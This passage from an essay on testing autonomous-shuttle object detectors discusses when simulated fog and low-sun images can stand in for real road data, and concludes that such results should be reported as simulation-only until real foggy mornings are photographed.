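The last reply is to accept part of the objection and limit the claim. Safaei and colleagues propose that a large difference in evidence can be a reason to reject or investigate simulation results, but a small one doesn't show that a system is safe. Fursa and colleagues found that scores in their simulator were 7 or 8 points lower than on real images with the same artificial effect, and they treat the simulator scores as a lower bound on real performance in moderate light. That works only while the simulator remains the harder test, and artificial fog was the easier test for the three detectors in the earlier example.

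When there is no real data for a condition or anything close to it, a tester can't turn results on made images into a detection rate for the road. The tester can still report that a detector fails when a program removes a known amount of contrast, and can recommend a closer look. The shuttle's 100 m fog doesn't have this problem, because a few foggy mornings with a visibility meter and some mannequins would provide real data for comparison. The limit applies more to fog with the sun low ahead. Until the operator has photographed at least one such morning, the tester should report any figure for that condition as a result for simulated fog and sun only.
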